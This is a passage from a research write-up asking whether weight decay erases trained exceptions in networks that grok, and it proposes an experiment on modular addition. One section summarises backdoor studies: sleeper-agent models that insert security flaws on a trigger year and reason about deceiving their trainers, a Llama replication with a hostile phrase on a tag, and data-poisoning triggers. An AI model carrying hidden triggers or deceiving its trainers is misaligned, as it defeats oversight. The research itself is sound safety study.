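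Liang and Li also experimented with language, using Phi-1.5 (about 1.3 billion parameters) and invented facts about fictional authors. The model never grokked as a whole, so they compared questions whose loss had hardly changed after epoch 20 with questions whose loss kept falling until training ended at epoch 100. For sets of 50 questions, gradient ascent reduced a score that measures how easily someone could extract the answers. The score fell from 0.597 to 0.344 for the early group and to 0.518 for the late group. Liang and Li call the early group "locally grokked", but a loss that settles early doesn't show that generalization came late, so the result is better evidence about early and late learning than about grokking.

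Their measurements of gradients are more relevant to exceptions. They compared the direction in which the images to be forgotten would push the ResNet's weights with the direction in which the other images would. The similarity, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones, was 0.999 before grokking and 0.426 after. Before grokking, training on the remaining images would therefore also have reinforced most of what the network had learned about the missing ones. Afterwards it would have done so much less, leaving what the network had learned about them more exposed to weight decay. If exceptions behave similarly, a restriction that the trainer stops training on might last reasonably well until the network groks and then fade. But the similarity could also have fallen simply because a network that fits all its training images has very small gradients, and a few unusual images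 can dominate their direction.

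## Evidence from larger models

Larger models provide only indirect evidence about exceptions. The most relevant studies rarely vary weight decay on its own, and none tracks deliberately introduced exceptions through grokking.

### Generative models that learn the rule before they memorize

Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, trained models to generate black-and-white images that follow a hidden rule. They divided the 36 pixels of each image into equal groups, each of which had to contain an even number of dark pixels. With groups of six, about a billion images follow the rule. The training set usually contained only 4,096 of them, so a model that has learned the rule can produce new valid images, while one that has memorized its data produces copies.

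The researchers recorded when more than 90% of the generated images first followed the rule, and when more than 10% first copied training images. They tested two types of model: a GPT-style transformer, which generates an image pixel by pixel, and a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually removes it. When the rule was simple enough, both types learned it first and began to copy later, the reverse of the order in grokking. The order also depended on the amount of data. With groups of six and only 1,024 or 2,048 images, the diffusion model memorized first and did not learn the rule.

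Wang, Finn and Liu then varied the weight decay, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0001, groups of six and 4,096 images:

| | GPT-style model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero decay settings | 0.001 to 10 | 0.000001 to 0.05 |
| Training steps | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Effect on memorization | later as decay rises | no strong effect |
| Effect on rule learning | small at moderate decay, slower from 1 upward | small at most settings, but the run at 0.01 failed to learn the rule |

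In the GPT-style model, the gap between learning the rule and memorizing was widest at a weight decay of 0.3. That exact value may be partly due to chance, because the model took anywhere from about 2,000 to 20,000 steps to learn the rule in repeated runs with the same group size and number of images. The start of memorization varied less, so the finding that weight decay delays memorization is more reliable.

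The weight decay probably slowed memorization and did not erase what the model had already memorized. According to the formula that Wang, Finn and Liu fitted to their GPT-style runs, a model with 4,096 training images begins to copy them after about 6,700 steps. At a decay of 0.3, a weight affected only by decay would lose just 18% of its size in that time. The model eventually memorized its images at decays of both 0.3 and 1.

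All the training images followed the rule, so memorizing an image never required the model to override it. If exceptions form as slowly as these memories did, strong weight decay could delay them past the end of training. The model would then follow the rule everywhere, and someone who tested it only after training might wrongly conclude that decay had erased exceptions the model had never learned.

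### Rare examples and compressed networks

Engineers compress networks by pruning, which deletes weights, or by quantization, which stores each weight with less precision. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) compared the predictions of pruned and unpruned image classifiers. Pruning barely changed overall accuracy but made the networks worse at classifying rare kinds of images. People also found the images on which the two versions disagreed harder to classify. Heavy pruning caused much more of this uneven damage than the quantization methods tested.

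Pruning differs from weight decay because it can delete a weight that the loss gradient would have maintained during training. A rare image also differs from an exception, because its correct label doesn't contradict what the network has learned from other images. The pruning result is relevant here mainly because it shows that average accuracy can hide the loss of a few important cases.

Merullo and colleagues, whose curvature method removed random labels from an image classifier, also applied it to OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters and publicly available training text. After the edit, the model completed 3.4% of a set of memorized passages word for word, down from 99.9%. On a separate set of memorized historical quotes, the figure fell from 99.9% to 16.1%.

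Merullo and colleagues compared their curvature edit with a method that learns which weights to remove from a list of memorized passages. That method cut exact completions to 6.0% on passages from the same source as its list, but only to 60.0% on the quotes. The curvature edit affected both sets without a list, so it seems that many unrelated memories lie in the same kind of weight directions. An edit aimed at verbatim text might therefore also remove an isolated exception, though they didn't test such an exception in a language model.

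The edit made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 19.0 to 22.8. The effect on other abilities varied widely:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95 to 106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93 to 99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74 to 86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66 to 74% |
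| Memorized passages | 3 to 16% |

Accuracy on facts fell most for the rare kinds. It fell by 78% relative to the original model for the heads of companies, but changed by only a few points for the largest cities of countries. The frequency ranking is approximate because the researchers took it from an earlier model with different training data. Still, the pattern fits the threshold argument for weight decay, in which a stored component is more likely to survive when a larger share of the training examples uses it.

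The losses in arithmetic are harder to interpret. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model repeated the original model's reasoning word for word but then gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the original model had memorized such sums or calculated them with weights that few other tasks use, so low curvature alone doesn't identify a memorized exception.

Some of the memorized text also remained accessible after the edit, like the traces of reverted exceptions in small networks. When the researchers changed the position of the prompts, the edited model reproduced an average of 13.3 tokens (words or parts of words) of a memorized passage, up from 6.6.

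### Conditional behaviour after further training

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a certain trigger appears in its input. It resembles a constraint in that the model behaves normally on all other inputs. Further training without the trigger is like removing the exceptions from a small network's training data.

The best-known experiment is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024). In one example, a language model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove such behaviours. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to write out reasoning about deceiving their trainers, even if the trainers later left that reasoning out. Adversarial training, which penalizes the bad behaviour on inputs found to provoke it, could instead teach a model to recognize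 its trigger more precisely.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a forum post about a replication with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, reports less consistent results. The researchers first trained each model to repeat a hostile phrase whenever a certain tag preceded a request. For some models, the normal answers used in this stage came from a model that had reasoned in writing before answering, with the reasoning removed. Every model initially repeated the phrase each time the tag appeared. The researchers then continued training without the tag, using either ordinary helpful answers or answers in a distinctive style of speech. The table shows whether the behaviour survived.

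| Model size | Answers written after reasoning | Optimizer | After ordinary answers | After answers in the distinctive style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | yes | Adam | mostly gone | gone |
| 70 billion | no | Adam | kept | gone |
| 70 billion | yes | SOAP | kept | gone |
| 8 billion | yes | Adam | kept | mostly gone |
| 8 billion | no | Adam | kept | kept |

In this replication, answers written after reasoning made the behaviour less durable, contrary to Anthropic's finding. The behaviour was most durable in one of the small models, even though that model had received the least training on the trigger. According to the post, this is weak evidence about size, since the behaviour had been easy to remove in other replications with small models. The set-ups also differed, as Anthropic started from its own Claude models without safety training, while the replication started from Llama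 models that already had some.

Models could retain the behaviour even after they stopped showing it. When the researchers trained models with the distinctive style to speak normally again, the hostile phrase came back, even when the training in that style had been free to change every weight. The style had apparently spread to inputs with the tag and suppressed the old behaviour there, without removing what the model had stored.

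In several other runs, the behaviour faded during training on ordinary answers and then returned as the same training continued, which the researchers couldn't explain or predict. A single test after further training, or a series of tests that stops too soon, can therefore miss a behaviour that the weights still contain.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) taught a language model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They then continued pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of general text, for at least 1,700 steps without the trigger. The behaviour weakened slowly. Three versions of the model had learned it from different mixtures of data, and it weakened by different amounts in each, although all three had shown it almost every time at the start.

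The versions had no single order of durability, because one lost the behaviour faster than another at first but showed it more often after 3,000 steps. With only three cases, Souly and colleagues draw no conclusion about which mixture makes a behaviour last. They also describe earlier findings on whether backdoors persist through later safety training as inconclusive, partly because Anthropic's models had not acquired their backdoors during pretraining.

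### Differences from modular addition

Weight decay can hardly explain the results of the Llama replication. The researchers taught the 70-billion-parameter models the behaviour with a weight decay of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.00002. If the decay worked as in AdamW, decay alone would take about 3.5 million steps to halve a weight, and the longest of these runs lasted 3,641 steps.

Most of the later training used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Decay can therefore shrink only the added weights, not those that stored the behaviour, and shrinking them would move the model back towards the old behaviour. So decay can't explain why the behaviour disappeared in some cases, and the behaviour's survival in others doesn't show that exceptions can withstand decay. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, the gradients from new text could have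 weakened the behaviour, either alone or together with decay.

Language models also see most of their training text only a few times, whereas the main network of Nanda and colleagues saw every training pair 40,000 times. The GPT-style image generator had gone through its data about 420 times by step 6,700, where the fitted formula predicts copying. In the replication, one of the 70-billion-parameter models trained for 2,940 steps of about 160 samples each, roughly one pass through its 470,000 different samples. It could hardly have learned the behaviour by memorizing each sample separately over many passes, as a small network memorizes wrong sums.

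It didn't need to, because half of the samples, about 235,000, contained the same tag and required the same kind of answer. By the threshold argument, a component shared by that many examples should withstand far stronger decay than a component used for one, so an isolated wrong label is a poor comparison. Restrictions on language models usually follow a pattern too, such as declining a whole category of requests. They are more like the rule "whenever the sum is 0, answer 1" than like 34 unrelated answers, so experiments with random labels probably underestimate how well they withstand decay while their examples remain in the training data.

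Finally, the language models could already write and answer questions before they learned the trigger. Unlike a network that groks, the Llama models learned their exception last, like the four-digit addition network of Du and colleagues, and no cleanup phase followed. Their results are therefore more relevant to a restriction added to a finished model than to one that must last while the model is still developing its general abilities.

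## An experiment on modular addition that would answer the question

The experiment proposed here would test this directly by training exceptions into a network that groks and tracking them through cleanup, with weight decay on in some copies of the network and off in others. Most of the parts already exist. Nanda and colleagues provide a notebook that reproduces their networks, and Doshi and colleagues released their code for training with wrong labels.

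### The networks

The main network is the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues, trained on 30% of the pairs modulo 113. It represents each number as a list of 128 values and has four attention heads, 512 neurons and about 227,000 weights. The base run uses AdamW for 40,000 steps, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Every step uses the whole training set, because small batches alone made exceptions revert in Doshi and colleagues' experiments.

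Repeating the experiment on a simpler network, the two-layer ReLU network of Liu and Lu, would test whether the result depends on the transformer. The network has 513 neurons because Liu and Lu used only odd widths, at which ReLU networks tend to generalize better on these tasks. Unlike the transformer, it has an adjustable offset on each answer's score, and its separate input weights let it store an exception for one order of a pair without storing it for the other. If it doesn't grok on 30% of the table, the training share can go up to 50%, as in Liu and Lu's runs.

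Before the main runs, the experimenter should repeat two runs with known outcomes. Doshi and colleagues' network of 500 quadratic neurons, trained with 35% of its labels randomized, kept its exceptions without weight decay and lost nearly all of them at a decay of 15. Each run takes only 2,000 steps. If the measurements don't show that contrast, the code has a mistake, and a finding that exceptions survive in the transformer would mean little.

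### Three kinds of exception

The design compares exceptions that have nothing in common with exceptions that follow a pattern:

| Kind | Changed label | Pairs it applies to | In the training set | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | each pair gets its own wrong answer | 34 | 34 | 0 |
| One sum | 1 whenever the sum is 0 | 113 | 34 | 79 |
| One input | 1 whenever the first number is 7 | 112 | 34 | 78 |

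The pair (7, 107) really does sum to 1, so it isn't an exception and doesn't count.

A random split would put between about 24 and 44 of the zero-sum pairs in the training set. Fixing the number at 34 in every run keeps the three kinds comparable. The 79 held-out pairs test whether the constraint extends to new inputs, but this test is meaningful only after the network has grokked.

Unlike the other exceptions, the one-sum exceptions leave no training example with the answer 0, so a network might avoid 0 only because it has never seen that answer. Two sets of runs without exceptions test this possibility. In the first, all 3,830 training labels are correct. In the second, the experimenter leaves the 34 zero-sum pairs out of the training set. If the networks in the second set still answer 0 on held-out pairs, the missing label isn't enough to produce the constraint, so it must come from the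 exceptions.

Random pairs also differ from the patterned kinds in two ways, since they share neither a condition nor an answer. A small extra group of 34 random pairs, all given the answer 1, tests the effect of a shared answer alone. If these exceptions last as long as the one-sum exceptions, a shared answer is enough to make them durable.

### Choosing the strength of decay

Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, varied weight decay with all labels correct. Verma trained four-layer transformers with AdamW on half of the addition table modulo 97, at the same learning rate of 0.001. The networks hardly ever grokked when weight decay was below about 0.016. Nearly all of them grokked when it was between 0.1 and 2, and the time to grok fell from 1,090 epochs at 0.1 to 83 epochs at 2. At 10, their attention heads collapsed into identical patterns.

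Together with the range that Nanda and colleagues tested, this suggests the following settings for the transformer:

| Decay | Steps to halve an unsupported weight | Steps to train | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 400,000 | Nanda and colleagues' network never grokked here |
| 0.1 | 6,931 | 400,000 | weakest setting at which Verma's networks grokked reliably |
| 0.3 | 2,310 | 133,000 | weak end of Nanda and colleagues' range |
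| 1 | 693 | 40,000 | base run |
| 3 | 231 | 40,000 | strong end of Nanda and colleagues' range |
| 10 | 69 | 40,000 | Verma's networks collapsed |

Runs with weaker decay need more steps. In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) derives that, for linear models with weak decay, the time to grok is inversely proportional to the learning rate times the decay. If every run lasted 40,000 steps, exceptions at a decay of 0.1 might appear to survive only because cleanup had not begun. Below the base setting, the run lengths in the table therefore increase in inverse proportion to the decay. This is probably more than enough, because a twentyfold increase in decay made Verma's networks grok only 13 times sooner. A decay of 0.02 would require two million steps under the same rule, so the design omits it.

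These values are starting points, and a pilot with correct labels should test them first. Verma found that the decay needed for grokking differs several-fold between architectures. Four-layer networks without attention needed a decay of about 0.05, at which three of ten grokked, and all ten grokked at 0.07. How much decay is too much also depends on the network. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a model with 12,000 parameters trained on addition modulo 10 grokked in 90% of runs at a decay of 0.1 and in none at a decay of 1, which is the standard setting for the larger transformer.

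After the pilot, the experimenter can locate the transition in a few runs by repeatedly halving the gap between the strongest weight decay that keeps the exceptions and the weakest that removes them. With cross-entropy loss, Doshi and colleagues found exceptions reverting only in a narrow band of weight decay, which the steps from 1 to 3 and from 3 to 10 could easily miss.

In long training, a network can also lose the rule well after learning it. Verma continued 20 networks to 20,000 epochs, nearly 200,000 steps. All five networks at a decay of 0.1 still generalized at the end, but only three of the five at a decay of 1 did. In one network that lost the rule, test accuracy fell to 46%. Exceptions that disappear in such a collapse haven't reverted to the rule label, because the network no longer gives that label reliably for any pair. The runs without exceptions should therefore last as long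 as the runs with them, to show how often collapse happens on its own.

Every run should also record the weight norm. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that, for a given network and decay setting, grokking happens when the norm falls to a particular value, which varies by only a few percent. For one network tested, this value was about 49 at a decay of 3, 55 at a decay of 1 and 63 at a decay of 0.3. Exceptions take extra weight to store. If they delay grokking, the record would show whether the norm falls more slowly or whether it reaches its usual value and the network still doesn't generalize.

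### What else to vary

Apart from the decay setting, the design changes one thing at a time from the base run:

| Factor | Base run | Other values |
|---|---|---|
| Number of random exceptions | 34 | 10, 100, 340 |
| Copies of each exception | 1 | 3, 10, 30 |
| Neurons in the transformer | 512 | 128, 2,048 |
| Time in the training data | throughout | leave after memorization, leave just before cleanup, arrive after grokking |

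The number of exceptions and the number of copies of each should be varied separately because they test different things. A set of 340 random exceptions has about the same share of the training loss as 34 exceptions with ten copies each. But the larger set requires the network to store ten times as many separate facts, while copying gives each fact ten times the weight in the loss. If exceptions revert because the gradient for each one is too weak, adding copies should help the network retain them, and adding more exceptions shouldn't. If they revert because the network runs out of capacity, adding more exceptions should hurt retention.

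The experimenter has to time the changes by each network's own phases rather than by fixed step numbers. Cleanup began at step 9,400 in Nanda and colleagues' main network, but it may begin earlier or later in another network, and exceptions may shift it further. Each network therefore trains twice. In the first pass, it trains to the end while the experimenter saves its complete state every 100 steps. The experimenter then identifies the key frequencies in the finished network, uses them to compute restricted and excluded loss for all the saved states, and finds where each phase began. In the second pass, the experimenter returns to the right saved state, changes the data or the weight decay, and resumes training from there.

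To remove the exceptions, the experimenter deletes the 34 pairs without replacing them. Adding them back with correct labels would teach the network the rule's answers directly, so forgetting the exceptions would be no evidence about decay. In a matching run, the experimenter deletes 34 ordinary pairs at the same point in training to show the effect of the smaller training set alone. Measurements should be frequent at first, because the calculation for an isolated memory stored in two weights predicts a reversion after only 68 steps at a decay of 1. A check every 1,000 steps would miss how the reversion happened.

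Exceptions added late should be pairs the network hasn't trained on. Otherwise it would have to unlearn a correct answer as well as learn a wrong one, which exceptions present from the start never required. The two groups should be compared after equally long training on the exceptions, at the same weight decay.

### Switching decay off when cleanup begins

The most informative runs start from one saved state, taken just before cleanup. From there, the experimenter trains four copies of the network:

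| | Decay stays at 1 | Decay goes to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Exceptions stay in the data** | decay acts against the gradient from the exceptions | nothing shrinks the exceptions directly |
| **Exceptions leave the data** | decay and the gradient from ordinary sums can both remove them | only the gradient from ordinary sums can remove them |

The four copies have the same history until the split, so any differences between them come from what happens afterward. If exceptions revert on the left and survive on the right, decay during cleanup is responsible. If they revert in both columns, there is another cause, such as a circuit whose scores grow until they exceed those of the memory. The bottom right copy is also the best test of whether ordinary sums overwrite exceptions without help from decay.

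The copies without decay may still generalize. In the theoretical model of *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), delayed generalization can happen without weight decay, and regularization determines whether the network can reach a given test performance. The transformer also has a nearly complete circuit by the start of cleanup. If test accuracy stays low in the copies without decay, there would be no cleanup to observe in them, but the experimenter can split the network again a little later, after test accuracy has risen but before the weights have stopped shrinking.

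Each copy must start with the original run's weights and AdamW's running averages of past gradients, because resetting those averages could disturb the exceptions even if weight decay stayed the same. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) therefore saved the weights, the averages and the state of the random number generator.

Their experiment is the closest model for this part of the design. They changed the weight decay for 500 epochs, set it back to its usual value, and measured how much earlier or later the network generalized. One of their three tasks was addition modulo 67, for which they used 16 networks, a usual decay of 2 and changes of up to 0.25 in either direction. This task required 68,320 copies.

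Changing weight decay soon after the network had fit its training data shifted when it generalized, but the shifts had no consistent relation to the size or direction of the change. When the change came later, while test accuracy was still at chance, larger increases made the network generalize sooner and larger decreases made it generalize later. The changes were small. In 500 steps, a decay of 2 removes 63% of an unsupported weight, and a decay of 2.25 removes 68%.

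Late changes affected when the network generalized but hardly affected the solution it found. Lin and Wang took the weights of the changed and unchanged networks when each first reached 95% test accuracy, and measured test loss along the straight line between them. For late changes, the loss barely rose anywhere on that line.

These results mean that an early change to the decay or the data could speed up or delay grokking unpredictably in the proposed experiment, so it is better to compare networks at the same phase than at the same step. But all of Lin and Wang's changes ended at least 500 epochs before the unchanged network reached 95% test accuracy, and their networks had no exceptions. Nobody has measured what such a change does during cleanup.

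A stronger temporary change in weight decay would test whether the loss of an exception is permanent. The decay would rise from 1 to 5 for 500 steps and then return to 1, with the exceptions in the data throughout. Those 500 steps would shrink an unsupported weight to 8% of its original size, compared with 61% at a decay of 1. By the earlier calculation, a two-weight memory that can survive at a decay of 1 should grow back afterwards, while a three-weight memory may not.

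The burst should be applied at several points in training, with the same strength and length each time. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) proposes that a fixed total amount of decay steers a transformer towards the general solution only if applied within a certain window, after memorization has levelled off. According to Verma, that work found no such window on modular arithmetic. But those findings concern whether a network learns the rule, and the timing of decay could still affect whether it erases exceptions.

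### What to measure

At every checkpoint, the experimenter sorts the answers to the 34 trained exceptions into three groups:

- **Kept:** the network gives the trained answer.
- **Reverted:** the network gives the rule label.
- **Otherwise wrong:** the network gives any other answer.

Training accuracy combines reversions and other errors. A network that has lost its exceptions should have many reversions and few other errors, while a collapsing network should have many other errors. Answers on the held-out pairs of a patterned constraint can be sorted into the same three groups. For random exceptions, testing each pair in the opposite order would also show whether the memory has spread to it.

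These shares change only when an answer flips, but the score margin shows what happens before then. The margin is the trained answer's score minus the rule label's score, so it is positive while the network keeps the exception and negative after a reversion. Because decay can shrink all scores together, the experimenter should divide the margin by the correct answer's average lead on ordinary pairs. A falling ratio then means the exception is weakening relative to the rule.

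The margin can also show whether any trace of an exception remains after the network reverts to the rule label. For each exception, the experimenter compares the margin in this network with the margin in a second network that started from the same weights but never trained on exceptions. If the margin still favors the trained answer more in the first network, some trace of the exception has probably survived. A difference on one exception could be chance, so the comparison uses the average over all 34.

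Restricted and excluded loss show where in the output the exception lies. The experimenter computes them separately for exceptions, ordinary training pairs and unseen pairs. For exceptions, it is simplest to look at the answers that remain after each deletion:

| Where the exception lies | Answer from the key frequencies alone | Answer without the key frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the circuit's waves | rule label | trained answer |
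| Within the circuit's waves | trained answer | neither, on most pairs |
| Nowhere, after complete erasure | rule label | neither, on most pairs |

Excluded loss alone would be misleading for a one-sum constraint. It is measured after deleting the key frequencies, so if the network stores the constraint in those frequencies, excluded loss would be as high as if weight decay had erased the constraint. The network's answer from the key frequencies alone distinguishes the two cases.

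Both losses split the network's output, so they can't show whether the rule and the exceptions share neurons. Frequency filtering can help because it separates the weights inside each neuron. It works best in the two-layer check network, for which Liu and Lu designed it. The experimenter can also remove neurons in order of their IPR, as Doshi and colleagues did, and count how many exceptions and ordinary sums the network stops answering correctly at each stage.

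### Testing for a hidden trace by relearning

None of these measurements proves that a reverted exception has left no trace, since the trace could have a form they don't detect. Retraining tests for a trace without requiring us to know its form. If a trace remains, the network should relearn its old exceptions faster than it learns new ones.

The experimenter makes two copies of a network whose exceptions have reverted. One copy trains again on the 34 old exceptions, and the other trains on 34 new ones of the same kind, for example with a different sum or a different first number. Both copies also continue to train on the ordinary sums, with weight decay off and the same optimizer settings. The experimenter counts the steps until each copy gives the trained answer for half of its exceptions.

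The old set might be easier to learn for reasons unrelated to its history, so a network trained without exceptions should also learn both sets as a control. If the control takes equally long on each set but the first network relearns the old set faster than the other set, the first network has kept a trace of the exceptions, which means they were suppressed rather than erased. If the first network shows no advantage for the old set, any remaining trace is too weak to help with relearning. That would be about the strongest evidence of erasure that a behavioural test can give, though not proof.

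A stricter version of the test is possible for random pairs. The experimenter retrains the network on only 17 of the 34 exceptions and tests it on the other 17. Each exception has its own arbitrary answer, so the first 17 give no information about the rest. A network that guessed at random would get three or more of the 17 right less than once in 2,000 tries. If the retrained network gets several right, their answers must still have been in the weights. This version doesn't work for patterned exceptions, because the network could learn the pattern again from half of the pairs.

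### What each theory predicts

The theories of weight decay differ most clearly about what should make exceptions last longer:

| Account | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak decay removes only what the training data don't require | exceptions that stay in the data survive at a decay of 0.1, even after the network groks | they revert at 0.1 while the network still fits its ordinary sums |
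| An exception reverts when storing it costs too much weight | ten copies of each exception raise the decay it can withstand, and one-sum exceptions outlast random pairs | neither the copies nor the pattern makes a difference |
| Exceptions compete for limited room | 340 random exceptions revert under weaker decay than 34, and wider networks keep more of them | neither number nor width matters |
| A patterned constraint becomes part of the circuit | the network answers 1 on most of the 79 held-out pairs | it keeps the 34 trained exceptions but answers 0 on the 79 |
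| The outcome depends on training history | at some decay settings, early exceptions survive but late ones never take hold | both groups end with the same share kept at every setting |
| Something other than decay removes exceptions during cleanup | exceptions revert equally often when decay goes to 0 | they revert only in the copies that keep their decay |

Several of these accounts can be true at once. For the first two, the experiment would mainly find the weight decay strength at which one stops applying and the other begins.

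If the network answers 0 on the 79 pairs at the end of training, the constraint may never have extended to them, or the network may have answered 1 at first and lost that answer during cleanup. We can only tell which happened by testing the network on these pairs regularly during training.

Exceptions might keep the network from grokking at all. Swaroop's results suggest this is unlikely with 34 exceptions (less than 1% of the training set) but could well happen with 340 (almost 9%). Runs that fail to grok would show that exceptions can keep the network from learning the rule, but we couldn't use them to study cleanup.

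The numerical limit from the simplified calculation doesn't apply to AdamW, so testing it needs a separate set of runs. Plain gradient descent would match the formula best but is hardly practical. Only one of the settings Liu and Lu tried produced noticeable generalization, and its test accuracy was still low and rising after 200,000 epochs. Adam with the penalty in the loss is the better choice.

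The formula's limits were about 0.00013 for isolated exceptions and 0.0044 for 34 exceptions that share their storage. The second value may be too high to test, since the network of Wang, Yao and colleagues failed to learn at 0.001 with this form of decay. Random exceptions should therefore revert somewhere near 0.00013, while one-sum exceptions should survive at every setting that lets the network learn to add. If both kinds revert at the same decay, either the formula is wrong about shared storage or the network hasn't found a way to share it.

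### How many networks it takes

A small set of exceptions gives an imprecise measurement. One percent of the training set is 38 pairs. If a network has an even chance of keeping each pair, independently of the others, the share it keeps has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, or 8.6 with 34 pairs. A single network that kept 50% of its 38 exceptions would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 34 to 66%.

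The real uncertainty is probably greater, because exceptions in the same network may not revert independently. Doshi and colleagues saw training accuracy drop suddenly, as if many exceptions had reverted together. In the extreme case, each network keeps all or none of its exceptions, so 34 exceptions provide no more information than one. The table gives the standard error for 34 exceptions when half of them survive on average. The middle column assumes an illustrative correlation of 0.2 between exceptions in the same network.

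| Networks per condition | Exceptions revert independently | Correlation of 0.2 | All or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6 points | 23.6 points | 50 points |
| 5 | 3.8 | 10.6 | 22.4 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 7.5 | 15.8 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| 50 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 7.1 |

With 20 networks in each condition and a correlation of 0.2, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of about 7.5 points, because it combines the uncertainty of both. The experiment could therefore reliably detect only differences of around 20 points or more. If the exceptions all revert together, the difference would have to be about 40 points to be detected. Adding exceptions to each network would help only to the extent that they revert independently, and it would also change the question, since a deliberate constraint usually has few exceptions.

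Every condition should use the same 20 sets of starting weights and the same training pairs, changing only the labels, the decay or the schedule. The experimenter can then compare each network with its counterparts in the other conditions, which removes much of the variation between starting points. The four copies from a single saved state are matched even more closely.

The share of networks that grok is also uncertain. Verma found that three of ten networks without attention grokked at a decay of 0.05, which is compatible with a true rate of about 11 to 60%. The results for each condition should therefore include how many networks grokked and the share of exceptions kept, both for those networks and for all of them. If networks that keep their exceptions grok less often, counting only the networks that grokked would make decay seem to erase more exceptions than it does.

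One person with a good graphics card should be able to run this experiment. Doshi and colleagues produced their main phase diagrams in 72 hours on a single consumer card, using well over a thousand runs of 2,000 steps each. The base run of the transformer has 20 times as many steps, and the runs at a decay of 0.1 have 200 times as many, so it makes sense to begin with the four copies from the start of cleanup at a decay of 1. With 20 networks for each of the three kinds of exception, that takes 60 full runs and 240 shorter ones.
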